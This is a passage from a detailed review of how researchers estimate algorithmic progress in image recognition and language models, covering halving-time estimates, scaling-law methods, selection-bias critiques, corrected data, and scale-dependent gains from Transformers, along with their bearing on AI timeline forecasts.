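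These shares do not show what would have happened if compute had stopped growing. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objected that much of the algorithmic share would therefore disappear without more compute. Another replied that most of the experiments are small, so halting only the largest runs would not slow them much.

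### Why the two figures differ

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap between nine months and 16 months. The first is that AlexNet's score is too easy a target. An old design can reach a low score with some extra compute, so later designs save little, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a high score. To illustrate this, they used their fitted model to calculate the halving time at several accuracy levels, now counting only the network's single best guess. The halving time is 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, 6.7 months at 80 percent, 5.4 months at 84 percent and 0.7 months at 88 percent.

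These numbers do not explain the gap. At AlexNet's accuracy on this measure, about 63 percent, the model still gives a halving time of less than eight months, half of what Hernandez and Brown found. The tenfold variation that Alexander cites comes almost entirely from the last step, between 84 and 88 percent, and is probably an artifact of the model. With the methods of 2012 and a training set of AlexNet's size, the fitted value of D limits accuracy to about 86 percent, however much compute the network gets. As accuracy approaches that limit, the compute required goes to infinity, so a slight rise in the limit looks like a vast gain in efficiency.

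A different version of the explanation is more plausible. Hernandez and Brown tested networks such as ResNet-50 far below the accuracy they were designed to reach. Erdil and Besiroglu used each network at the accuracy its own paper reported, so their data reflect how well each design does what it does best. Their calculation at 60 percent accuracy cannot detect this effect, because the model assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor for every network.

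Progress is not always faster on harder targets. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) uses training curves from published papers to study programs that learn by trial and error. On 57 Atari games, the number of game frames needed to match DQN, the weakest of four reference programs, halved every 11 months, while the number needed to match C51, the strongest, halved every 18 months. Halving times on simulated control tasks varied more widely, from 4 to 24 months. Ho and colleagues summarise Dorner's results as 5 to 18 months. These results are not directly comparable with the figures for image recognition, because Dorner counted experience rather than compute, and a program can learn from fewer frames by doing more computation on each.

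Erdil and Besiroglu's second explanation is that retraining modernises the old networks. Hernandez and Brown ran AlexNet on recent software, so it may have benefited from improvements made after 2012, which would shrink the measured gain. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged one such benefit, a better way of setting the network's initial parameters. Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise faster software libraries for graphics chips more. But a faster library reduces the time a chip takes, not the number of operations, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. Faster libraries could affect the comparison only through the entries in the later dataset whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from chip time, assuming that the chips ran at a fixed fraction of their top speed.

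Retraining keeps the target and the software fixed but covers few networks, and the result depends on how well someone tunes each one. Using published results covers many more networks but counts anything else that improved over the years as algorithmic progress. For example, a co-author of the 2022 paper said in the LessWrong discussion that researchers had learned to fit their networks to the peculiarities of ImageNet, and that some of that skill is useless on other pictures. The samples also differ, because Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks designed by automated search, which would exclude EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold gain. Chance alone could also explain the difference between the two results, since the confidence interval extends to 25 months.

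### Who used the faster figure

In *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (June 2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth concluded from the new number that algorithms were probably improving faster than training compute was growing. He recalled that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, far faster than algorithms had improved, but that this growth had since slowed. AlphaGo Zero had used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and six years later GPT-4 had used perhaps 10 to 20 times as much. A newer estimate put the doubling time for the largest models' training compute at about 10 months, compared with nine months for algorithms.

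The confidence interval is too wide to distinguish nine months from 10, so Wentworth's case depended on his impression of language models. He credited at least a fourfold gain to Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should train smaller models on more text for the same compute, and also cited recent advances in prompting and fine-tuning. Some readers objected that Chinchilla was simply an increase in data. Wentworth answered that knowing to increase the data was the algorithmic advance. His figures for compute were weak because they relied on a single pair of data points, starting with AlphaGo Zero, which he himself called a high outlier. Epoch AI's dashboard lists a compute doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models, which would put compute well ahead of algorithms again.

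The author who had warned about ImageNet's peculiarities advised against using a point estimate of about one doubling a year to forecast timelines. He expected slower progress towards general AI than on ImageNet, partly because, as Cotra had argued, researchers can work on a benchmark directly. He thought some adjustment like hers was warranted, but he did not find her method very principled.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 estimates the compute needed for TAI from how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI first took the rate of algorithmic progress from a poll of its own researchers. In July 2023 it replaced the poll result with Erdil and Besiroglu's vision estimate, which it used as a distribution. Epoch AI gives this estimate as 0.4 OOM a year, or a halving time of nine months, with an 80 percent interval from 0.244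 to 0.775 OOM.

The model multiplies this rate by a factor to adjust for the difference between image recognition and TAI, again based on a staff poll. In the published specification the factor has a median of about 0.66, so the staff, like Cotra, expected progress towards TAI to be slower than on the benchmark. Applying it to 0.4 OOM a year lengthens the halving time to about 14 months. The model also caps efficiency gains at a median of about 5 OOM beyond the algorithms of 2023, which matches the highest of Cotra's caps. Its median date for TAI was 2029, compared with Cotra's 2052, but the rate of algorithmic progress is only one reason for the difference, since the compute requirement and the growth in spending differ too.

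## The eight-month estimate for language models

Epoch AI's 2023 forecast used a rate of algorithmic progress from image recognition. In March 2024 Ho and colleagues, a team that included Erdil and Besiroglu, adapted the same method to language models and estimated a halving time of eight months. Neither of their main 95 percent intervals included 24 months, the shortest halving time Cotra had assumed for any anchor.

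Ho and colleagues had to infer algorithmic progress because a list of published models does not show it directly. They estimated how much of the improvement in language models came from larger models and more text, and attributed the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this common approach to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. The remainder attributed to algorithms includes anything else that improved over the years, and an error in the estimated effect of scale changes its size.

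### 231 models and three test sets

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, L, is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ho and colleagues used perplexity because researchers had reported it on the same texts for many years. Their test sets were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. They gathered results for about 400 models from some 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text that the analysis needed. For the main analysis they kept at most three models from any paper,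 which removed about 50 more.

The models span eight orders of magnitude of training compute, but about 80 percent of those with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 used more than ten times the top of that range. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models well below the frontier. Ho and colleagues excluded models that had learned from the outputs of larger ones, so distillation does not explain the fast rate.

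### From a scaling law to a halving time

The method starts from the scaling law that DeepMind published with Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the errors shrink as N and D grow.

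Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which after t years of progress are N × e^(at) and D × e^(bt). The scaling law becomes

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t),

where α_year = α × a and β_year = β × b. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same N and D, the two yearly terms account for the difference.

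Effective data doubles when e^(bt) reaches 2, which takes T_D = (β / β_year) × ln 2 years. The formula for parameters is the same, with α in place of β. If effective data doubles every 12 months and effective parameters every 24, then after two years the model behaves as if it had four times the data and twice the parameters. Effective compute has therefore grown eightfold, which is three doublings in 24 months, or one every 8 months.

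The fitted values were much less balanced. For parameters, α was 0.068 and α_year was 0.004, which gives a doubling time of 11.8 years. For data, β was 0.040 and β_year was 0.036, which gives 9.2 months. The combined doubling time is 8.7 months. The reported 8.4 months is the median from refitting the equation to random resamples of the data.

The data do not support the conclusion that nearly all the progress came from using text better, even though these numbers imply it. The 95 percent intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero, and in the resamples one tended to be high when the other was low. Their sum was much more stable and was positive in about 95 percent of the resamples. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters. The combined rate for compute is therefore more reliable than either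 of its parts.

Even the combined rate depends on a ratio of small numbers. With β at 0.040, doubling the text lowers the data term by 2.7 percent and a year of progress lowers it by 3.5 percent, so a year of progress is worth about 1.3 doublings of text. The 95 percent interval for β runs from 0.023 to 0.062. If β_year stayed at 0.036, the doubling time for data would be about 5 months at the low end of that interval and 14 months at the high end. An error in estimating how much extra text helps therefore produces an error of similar proportion in the estimated rate of progress.

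### Choosing among 90 specifications

Ho and colleagues compared 15 versions of the equation. Some gave each test set its own constants or its own rate of progress, and others allowed progress only in parameters or only in data. They fitted each version with six strengths of a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, which made 90 specifications. They compared these by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and checking how well it predicted the omitted model's result.

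Their preferred version gives each test set its own A and B but assumes the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It sets E to zero because the data could not determine its value. It explained about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out results. Another version predicted very slightly better but used two more parameters and produced a separate rate for each test set.

The preferred specification gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. Combining the ten specifications that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months and an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. This wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because nobody knows which specification is right.

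The comparison also provides some evidence that the passage of time matters. The best specification with no algorithmic progress had a prediction error about 30 percent larger than the preferred version. Progress could in principle have come through the exponents, since a better design might gain more from each increase in scale, but a version in which only the exponents changed predicted about as badly as one with no progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tests the same possibility on newer models and finds that the estimated benefit of compute rose after the first period, though none of the increases was statistically significant. Neither result rules out gains that depend on scale, which researchers can test more directly with controlled experiments.

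A simpler equation that used only total compute gave halving times of one to five months, but its average prediction error was about 15 times that of the preferred version. It treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens as equal to a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. The choice of equation can greatly change the estimated halving time, although most of the versions that predicted well gave similar estimates.

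Ho and colleagues also ran a check that did not depend on any of these equations. They looked for later models that matched the perplexity of a particular earlier one and compared their training compute. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for models at the level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and every 6.9 months at the level of Gopher. These comparisons rest on few models, vary by a factor of 2.5 with the choice of target, and agree only roughly with the main estimate.

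"Algorithmic progress in language models" tested whether progress had sped up by allowing the rate to change once, at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn. The median halving time was always shorter after the change, but the difference was large only for 2017. The paper did not treat this as strong evidence of acceleration. There was too little data to detect a modest change, so the result is also weak evidence for a constant rate.

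### Why compute still contributed more

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×. The compute used in large training runs had been doubling about every six months, and Ho and colleagues estimated that it grew around a million-fold over the period. Effective compute would then have grown about 22 billion-fold, or 10.3 orders of magnitude, with 6 from physical compute and 4.3 from algorithms.

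They also compared pairs of models using Shapley values, the averaging method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image classifiers. Scaling accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in predicted perplexity, and algorithms accounted for the rest. The algorithmic share was about 41 percent between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, a later type of recurrent network, but only about 7 percent between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3.

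Algorithms' share of progress fell because developers began to increase compute much faster around 2018, so algorithms contributed a smaller part of a larger total. The test for acceleration showed no slowdown in algorithmic progress after that year. For a model like Cotra's, the rate of algorithmic progress matters more than its share, because the model has separate terms for spending growth and cheaper hardware.

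The division of credit also depends on the assumption that progress is smooth. Between the LSTM of 2016 and the Transformer of 2018, the calculation attributes 79 percent of the improvement to additional parameters and about 21 percent to algorithms. The equation includes only two years of ordinary progress between them, with no jump for the new design. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the Transformer, they estimated that the design reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

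### Limits of the 22,000-fold figure

No pair of models in the data shows a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. One reason is that nobody in 2014 could have trained a model with enough compute for such a comparison. If the trend were right, matching a 2023 model that took 10^23 FLOP would require about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2014 methods.

The lack of direct observations matters because some innovations work only at certain scales. An older design can be more efficient than a Transformer in a small training run and much less efficient in a large one. A halving time fitted to models of many sizes averages over these differences. Ho and colleagues warned that their result does not show that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) support this warning, because they showed gains of perhaps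 only 20× over ten years at 10^16 FLOP.

The measured progress also includes better training data, which the method cannot separate from better algorithms. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training mix of a 1.3-billion-parameter model while keeping the total amount of text fixed. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59. An average year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, so this one change lowered it by as much as almost four years of average progress would.

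Ho and colleagues expected this effect to distort only a few models, but it shows how much a score on Wikipedia articles can depend on whether a model has trained on similar text. For a forecast of TAI, a gain from cleaner or more varied text may be as useful as one from a better algorithm, but a gain from adding Wikipedia may help with little besides predicting Wikipedia. Cotra lengthened her halving times because of this kind of gap between a narrow benchmark and TAI, and measuring progress on language models does not remove it.

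Changes in how researchers run the tests could also inflate the trend. Splitting words into smaller tokens, for instance, can lower perplexity by about 30 percent in an otherwise unchanged network. Ho and colleagues argued that year-to-year changes in testing were too small to explain an average improvement of 10 percent a year. This seems right for the trend as a whole, but a single change that shifts perplexity by 30 percent could distort comparisons between models tested before and after it.

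In the other direction, the estimate covers only pre-training and leaves out better fine-tuning, prompting and reasoning methods, which can improve a model after its main training run. If these methods also reduce the compute needed for TAI, total progress is faster than the eight-month figure implies.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that compute and algorithms improved together. A typical model from 2022 was both larger than one from 2014 and built with better methods, so comparing the two cannot show how much each change contributed. Separating their effects depends heavily on comparing models of different sizes from around the same date. The more those models gained from size, the less of the improvement over the years can be attributed to algorithms.

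### When better algorithms and larger budgets go together

That comparison works only if the quality of algorithms is unrelated to size among models from the same year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this is unlikely. Some developers have better methods than others, and a developer can test its methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use. The equation doesn't include these differences, so gains from better methods can be counted as gains from scale, or the reverse.

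In a simplified case, the loss depends only on the amount of training text and algorithmic efficiency, and doubling either lowers it by 3 percent. Lab B trains on twice as much text as lab A in the same year. A year later, both labs double their text and use methods that are twice as efficient, so each lab's loss falls by about 6 percent. Because efficiency doubles in a year, the true halving time is 12 months. The table shows what a researcher would estimate from the amounts of text, the dates and the losses alone.

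| Efficiency of B's methods relative to A's | B's advantage in the first year | Later gain credited to text | Later gain left for algorithms | Estimated halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3% | 3% | 3% | 12 months |
| Twice as efficient | 6% | 6% | 0% | no progress |
| About 30% less efficient | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 4 months |

In the second row, B's better methods make extra text look twice as valuable as it is, so the growth in text seems to explain the whole improvement. In the third row, B's worse methods offset half the benefit of its extra text, so the researcher concludes that text matters little and that algorithms improved by three doublings in a year. The labs' progress over time is the same in all three cases.

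Whitfill derives a general formula for the error. If g is the true yearly growth rate of efficiency and k is the yearly growth rate of training text, both on a logarithmic scale, then

measured rate − true rate = −(g + k) × c / (v + c).

Here v is the variance in the amount of text after removing its trend over time, and c is the covariance between the amount of text and the hidden quality of the algorithms. The formula assumes that v + c is positive. When c is positive, models with more text have better algorithms and the measured rate is too low; when c is negative, the measured rate is too high. In the third row of the table, g and k are both one doubling a year and c is −v/2, so the error is two doublings a year and the measured rate is three.

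The sign of c is hard to know. Whitfill suggests that the companies with the most data may also have the best algorithms, because both depend on engineering skill. That would make the eight-month estimate too slow. But a company with better algorithms might release the leading model with less data than its rivals, which would make the estimate too fast.

One detail of the WikiText data suggests that the estimated rate is too fast. Some early models with very large training sets, including GPT-2, were trained without Wikipedia and therefore did worse on this test, while many smaller models were trained on the training portion of the test collection. Larger training sets would then be associated with lower measured efficiency, as in the third row of the table. Ho and colleagues thought that only a small number of models had this problem, so it may not determine the direction of the overall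 bias.

### The size of the possible error

Whitfill simulated the problem using the actual dates and amounts of training text from the language-model data. He set the true growth of data efficiency at 45 percent a year, roughly half of what Ho and colleagues had found, and varied the correlation between text and hidden quality. The method's estimate was 16.5 percent a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93 percent with a correlation of −0.5.

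These are continuous growth rates, so 45 percent a year corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months, and the two distorted results correspond to about 50 months and 9 months. A true halving time only moderately shorter than Cotra's 24 months could therefore produce a result very close to the eight-month estimate. Whitfill cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much labs' algorithms differ, which he had to assume.

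He also gives a much longer halving time of about 76 months. In experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, the exponent β, which measures the value of extra text, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. The rate of data progress is β_year divided by β, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate of 8.4 months by that factor would produce the 76-month figure, which is longer than the 42 months on Cotra's lifetime anchor and would mean her rates had been too optimistic.

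The ninefold correction is probably far too large. Whitfill himself calls it a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested that most of the models they studied fell in a compute range where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes.

The two exponents also describe different quantities. The experimental value applies only to the part of the loss that more text can remove. Ho and colleagues set E to zero, so their exponent describes the whole loss, including the part that no amount of text can remove. Suppose the loss is 3.0, of which 2.0 is unavoidable and 0.5 comes from limited text. With an exponent of 0.37, doubling the text reduces the 0.5 to 0.39 and the total loss to 2.89. Fitting this drop of less than 4 percent with an equation that has no term for unavoidable loss would give an exponent of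 about 0.055.

A year of algorithmic progress and the value of text would both look smaller by about the same proportion, so the ratio between them would barely change. A low exponent is therefore poor evidence that the halving time is too short. Ho and colleagues tried an equation that included E and found similar exponents, but they estimated E to be close to zero in that fit, so the test could not show the effect of a realistic value.

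The broader objection remains even if one rejects the ninefold figure. The simulated errors of a factor of two or three do not depend on comparing exponents, and more data of the same kind would not remove them. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithms. Another option is to find an outside event that changed how much compute labs used without changing the quality of their algorithms.

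In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho accepted much of the criticism, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He agreed that his equation assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time, which he called clearly false. He still thought that efficiency was improving severalfold each year, because different methods and later datasets had produced similarly fast rates. The agreement among these estimates is more reassuring about the choice of equation than about selection bias, since Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate that relies on models whose developers chose how much compute to use.

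### Corrected data and a wider interval

The eight-month estimate and its intervals come from the first version of the paper. Ho and colleagues later rechecked their data and corrected errors. The table compares the first version with the one they published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, at the end of 2024. Figures are halving times in months, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses for the two main estimates.

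| Estimate | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several equations combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Preferred equation with E included | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Allowing for correlated results within a paper | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Adjusting for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Counting repeated passes through the text at full value | 9.1 | 1.7 |

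In the first version, the alternatives in the table gave 8 to about 9 months, which made the estimate look robust. After the corrections, the preferred equation and most of its variants gave 4.5 to about 6 months. The alternatives had agreed partly because they all used the same flawed data, so comparing them tested the choice of equation much better than the quality of the data.

The last row shows a less stable result. In this variant, a text that a model reads ten times counts as ten times as much text, and models are assumed to have made a single pass wherever a paper does not report the number of passes. The published interval runs from −7.3 to 20.2 months, where a negative halving time means efficiency got worse. Ho and colleagues argued that this way of counting is unrealistic because rereading the same text brings diminishing returns. When they allowed for diminishing returns and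 again assumed one pass where the number was missing, they found a halving time of 5.8 months.

The direct comparisons between models with similar scores also changed. The halving time at the level of Megatron-LM fell from 14.9 months to 11.7. Ho and colleagues dropped the comparisons at the levels of GPT-2 and Gopher, which had given the fastest rates, and added one at the level of the ALiBi model, with a halving time of 16.6 months. Both published halving times are well above the preferred estimate of 6.1 months but within the wide combined interval.

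The corrections also reduced the estimated gain from Chinchilla. The estimate was between 1.75× and 4× in the first version, depending on the scale of the model, and between 1.25× and 1.6× in the published version. The corrected range is well below the fourfold gain that Wentworth had credited to Chinchilla.

The combined interval also widened because Ho and colleagues changed which specifications they pooled. In the first version, they pooled the ten best, which could include the same equation several times with different penalties. They now used each equation once, including some that predicted less well, which better represents the uncertainty about which equation is right. Whitfill separately found a bug in the code, but Ho reported that it did not change the numbers very much.

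The published abstract still gives a halving time of about eight months, now with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 22 months. Ho's newsletter essay gives the estimate as an efficiency gain of 3× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 64×. The essay labels this range a 95 percent interval, but it matches the paper's 90 percent interval. The fast end of the full 95 percent interval is 0.9 months, or a gain of roughly 10,000× a year. Ho and colleagues said there was reason to be sceptical of such fast rates and reported them for transparency.

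The original, narrower interval remains in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the rate of progress as roughly 2× to 6× a year, which matches the first version's preferred estimate. In October 2026, Tadepalli used the estimate of 8.4 months, with its interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as one of four inputs to a model of automated AI research.

The slow end of the published 90 percent interval matters most for a forecast like Cotra's. Over ten years, the central estimate of a 14.3-month halving time lowers the compute requirement by 2.5 OOM, compared with 1.5 OOM at 24 months, the fastest rate Cotra assumed. At the interval's slow end of 22 months, the reduction is only 1.6 OOM. The central estimate still implies that her assumed progress was much too slow, but the corrected data no longer rule out a rate close to her fastest one.

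## Whether the measured gains come from better algorithms

Ho and colleagues estimated that training a language model was about 22,000 times as efficient in 2023 as it had been a decade earlier. If researchers' inventions produced that gain, removing them from a modern model should reverse it. Hans Gundlach, the first author of *The Price of Progress*, and six co-authors tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, posted in November 2025 and revised a year later. In small training runs, they could account for a gain of less than 10×.

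They traced most of the remainder to two changes whose benefit grows with compute. The larger is the switch to the Transformer, which dates from 2017, three years before Cotra's forecast.

### Removing inventions one at a time

The experiments began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters that included the main refinements developers had adopted since 2017. The team replaced one component at a time with an older version, retrained the model on web text and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

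| Component | Older and newer version | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network | After each block; before each block | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD; AdamW | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of tokens | Sinusoidal; rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function inside each layer | GeLU; SwiGLU | 1.17× |
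| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm; RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. The team built a "retro" Transformer with the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. The team suggests that components work best with others from the same period, so one old component reduces efficiency more in a modern design than it did in an old one.

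The total gain rose to 7.9× when the team measured from LSTM networks, which preceded the Transformer. For improvements that are hard to test in small models, the team used published estimates: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better training text and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together these gains come to less than 100×, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unaccounted for.

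### How an old invention can look like new progress

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of the earlier ones, while a Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. The team trained both designs at eight widths, ranging from 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters for the LSTMs and from 1.6 to 29 million for the Transformers, and put equal effort into tuning each design's learning rate. The LSTM followed the best practice of 2017, except that the team dropped a safeguard against memorising small datasets. Dropping it improved the LSTM's results.

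The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In the first version of the paper, it rose from 6.3× at about 10^15 FLOP to 26× at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gap between the modern and the retro Transformer and the gap between the two optimisers hardly changed with scale.

On a graph with the logarithm of compute along the bottom and the logarithm of the avoidable loss up the side, each design traces a roughly straight line. The Transformer's line is steeper, so the horizontal gap between the two, which is the efficiency gain, widens with scale. Suppose that the avoidable loss is a × C^(−p) for the LSTM and b × C^(−q) for the Transformer, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with C, the LSTM needs G times as much compute, where

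G = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1).

When q is larger than p, G rises with C. The table shows an invented case in which q is a third larger than p and the gain at 10^17 FLOP is 30×.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 3 × 10^18 | 30× |
| 10^20 | 3 × 10^22 | 300× |
| 10^23 | 3 × 10^26 | 3,000× |

The Transformer is the same in every row of the table. If developers increase compute by 4.2× a year, the rate the team uses for leading models, each step down the table takes just under five years. A researcher who measures efficiency against the LSTM would then record progress of about 61 percent a year, and could easily mistake it for the result of a series of new inventions, while one who measures against the original Transformer would record no progress.

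Gundlach's team found much the same with their own fitted lines. The efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. It does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because the team assumed that mixture-of-experts has a constant twofold advantage over them. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a stated amount of compute and an older algorithm for comparison.

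### Extending the lines to the frontier

To explain the 22,000× figure, the team extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 trend value for notable models, and added the Chinchilla correction. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, whereas Chinchilla's rule is to increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well in the range Kaplan's group tested, but beyond it the older one wastes more and more compute. The team calculated this gain from published scaling laws rather than measuring it.

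| | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain over LSTMs at about 10^15 FLOP | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Measured gain at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26× | 29× |
| Switch from LSTMs to Kaplan-style Transformers, extended to 2023 | 725× | 352× |
| Chinchilla correction in 2023 | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Yearly factor | 2.23× | 2.1× |
| Share of the total from the Transformer and Chinchilla | 89% | 88% |

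The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The first version also extended the calculation to 2025 and about 10^23 FLOP, which gave a total gain of 21,400× since 2017. The Transformer contributed a factor of 846 and Chinchilla a factor of nearly 10, together 91 percent of the total on that scale. The revised yearly factor of 2.1 corresponds to a halving time of about 11 months, fairly close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated.

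Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's numbers to estimate the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, with a halving time of about 13 months instead of 7. Almost all of the 155× would still have come from the switch to Transformers.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the total for 2023 depends on the lines staying straight for another five orders of magnitude, and the total for 2025 on nearly six. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this heroic and points out that the strength of scale dependence may itself change with scale. The total is also fragile. When the paper was revised, the measured gains at small scale rose slightly, but the extrapolated total fell by half. The revised paper gives a sensitivity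 range of 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year, and the upper end exceeds the gain that the team set out to explain.

A poorly tuned LSTM would also make the Transformer look better than it is. The team found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap or even change its slope. The field took years to learn how to scale Transformers, and nobody has put similar work into LSTMs. One comparison at an intermediate scale suggests that the first version's line was somewhat too steep. The line implied a 91× advantage for the Transformer at 2017 compute levels, while another study that the team cites found 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP.

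Other errors would make the total too low. The team treated the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites one study that found 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20, with the advantage still growing in both. The evidence that some gains depend on scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular total. Even a modest difference in scaling slope between algorithms would make gains from scaling up look like gains from better algorithms.

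### What is left after the Transformer

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, used these results to argue that language-model algorithms have improved slowly since 2018. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, set aside the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction and estimated the gains from all other improvements to the core learning algorithm. He allowed 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the small refinements that Gundlach's team had tested, and 2× for newer ones such as the Muon optimiser, which multiply to about 9×. A tenfold gain over eight years is about 30 percent a year, or a halving time of 32 months.

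He put other improvements in separate categories. Some methods let models handle much longer texts, which he thinks is important but could not quantify. Better data lowers the compute needed for a given benchmark score. Training on human feedback and training to reason both change what a model can do, and he does not think a single efficiency figure describes them well.

Another category is engineering that makes the same operations run faster on particular chips. This saves money without reducing the FLOP count, but the gains are limited because no chip can exceed its top speed. One reader collected published figures showing that large training runs used 30 percent of their chips' top speed in 2019 and between 38 and 55 percent from 2022 to 2024, which is less than a twofold gain.

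Byrnes suspects that such engineering inflates some estimates from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress had reached about 4× a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, sees utilisation fall from 60 to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then restores it to 60 percent. Its engineers might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But because utilisation has only returned to its earlier level, the growth in compute already reflects their work, and multiplying that growth by 1.5 would count the work twice. Amodei did not describe his calculation in enough detail to show whether it included such double counting.

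#### Objections to the 30 percent figure

The estimate depends on a short list of inventions. A reader named more than a dozen methods that Gundlach's team had not tested, mostly from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, and put the gain from Muon alone at about 2×. A member of the team replied that their study covers only the period up to mid-2023, so many of these methods fall outside it. Byrnes first estimated a gain of only 3× to 5×, then raised it to 10× after such comments. His estimate is clearly rough, since it at least doubled within days, but only a large error would change the yearly rate much. If the true gain since 2018 were 30×, the rate would be about 53 percent a year.

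Small experiments may also miss gains that appear in larger models. In the discussion under *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a reader compared the gain of three to four times from modern refinements in a 3-million-parameter Transformer with results from nanoGPT, a public project. Its contributors had used broadly similar changes to make a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 about ten times as efficient to train. That would suggest that the gains depend partly on scale. However, contributors to the nanoGPT speed contest compete on training time, and some of their gains come from faster code.

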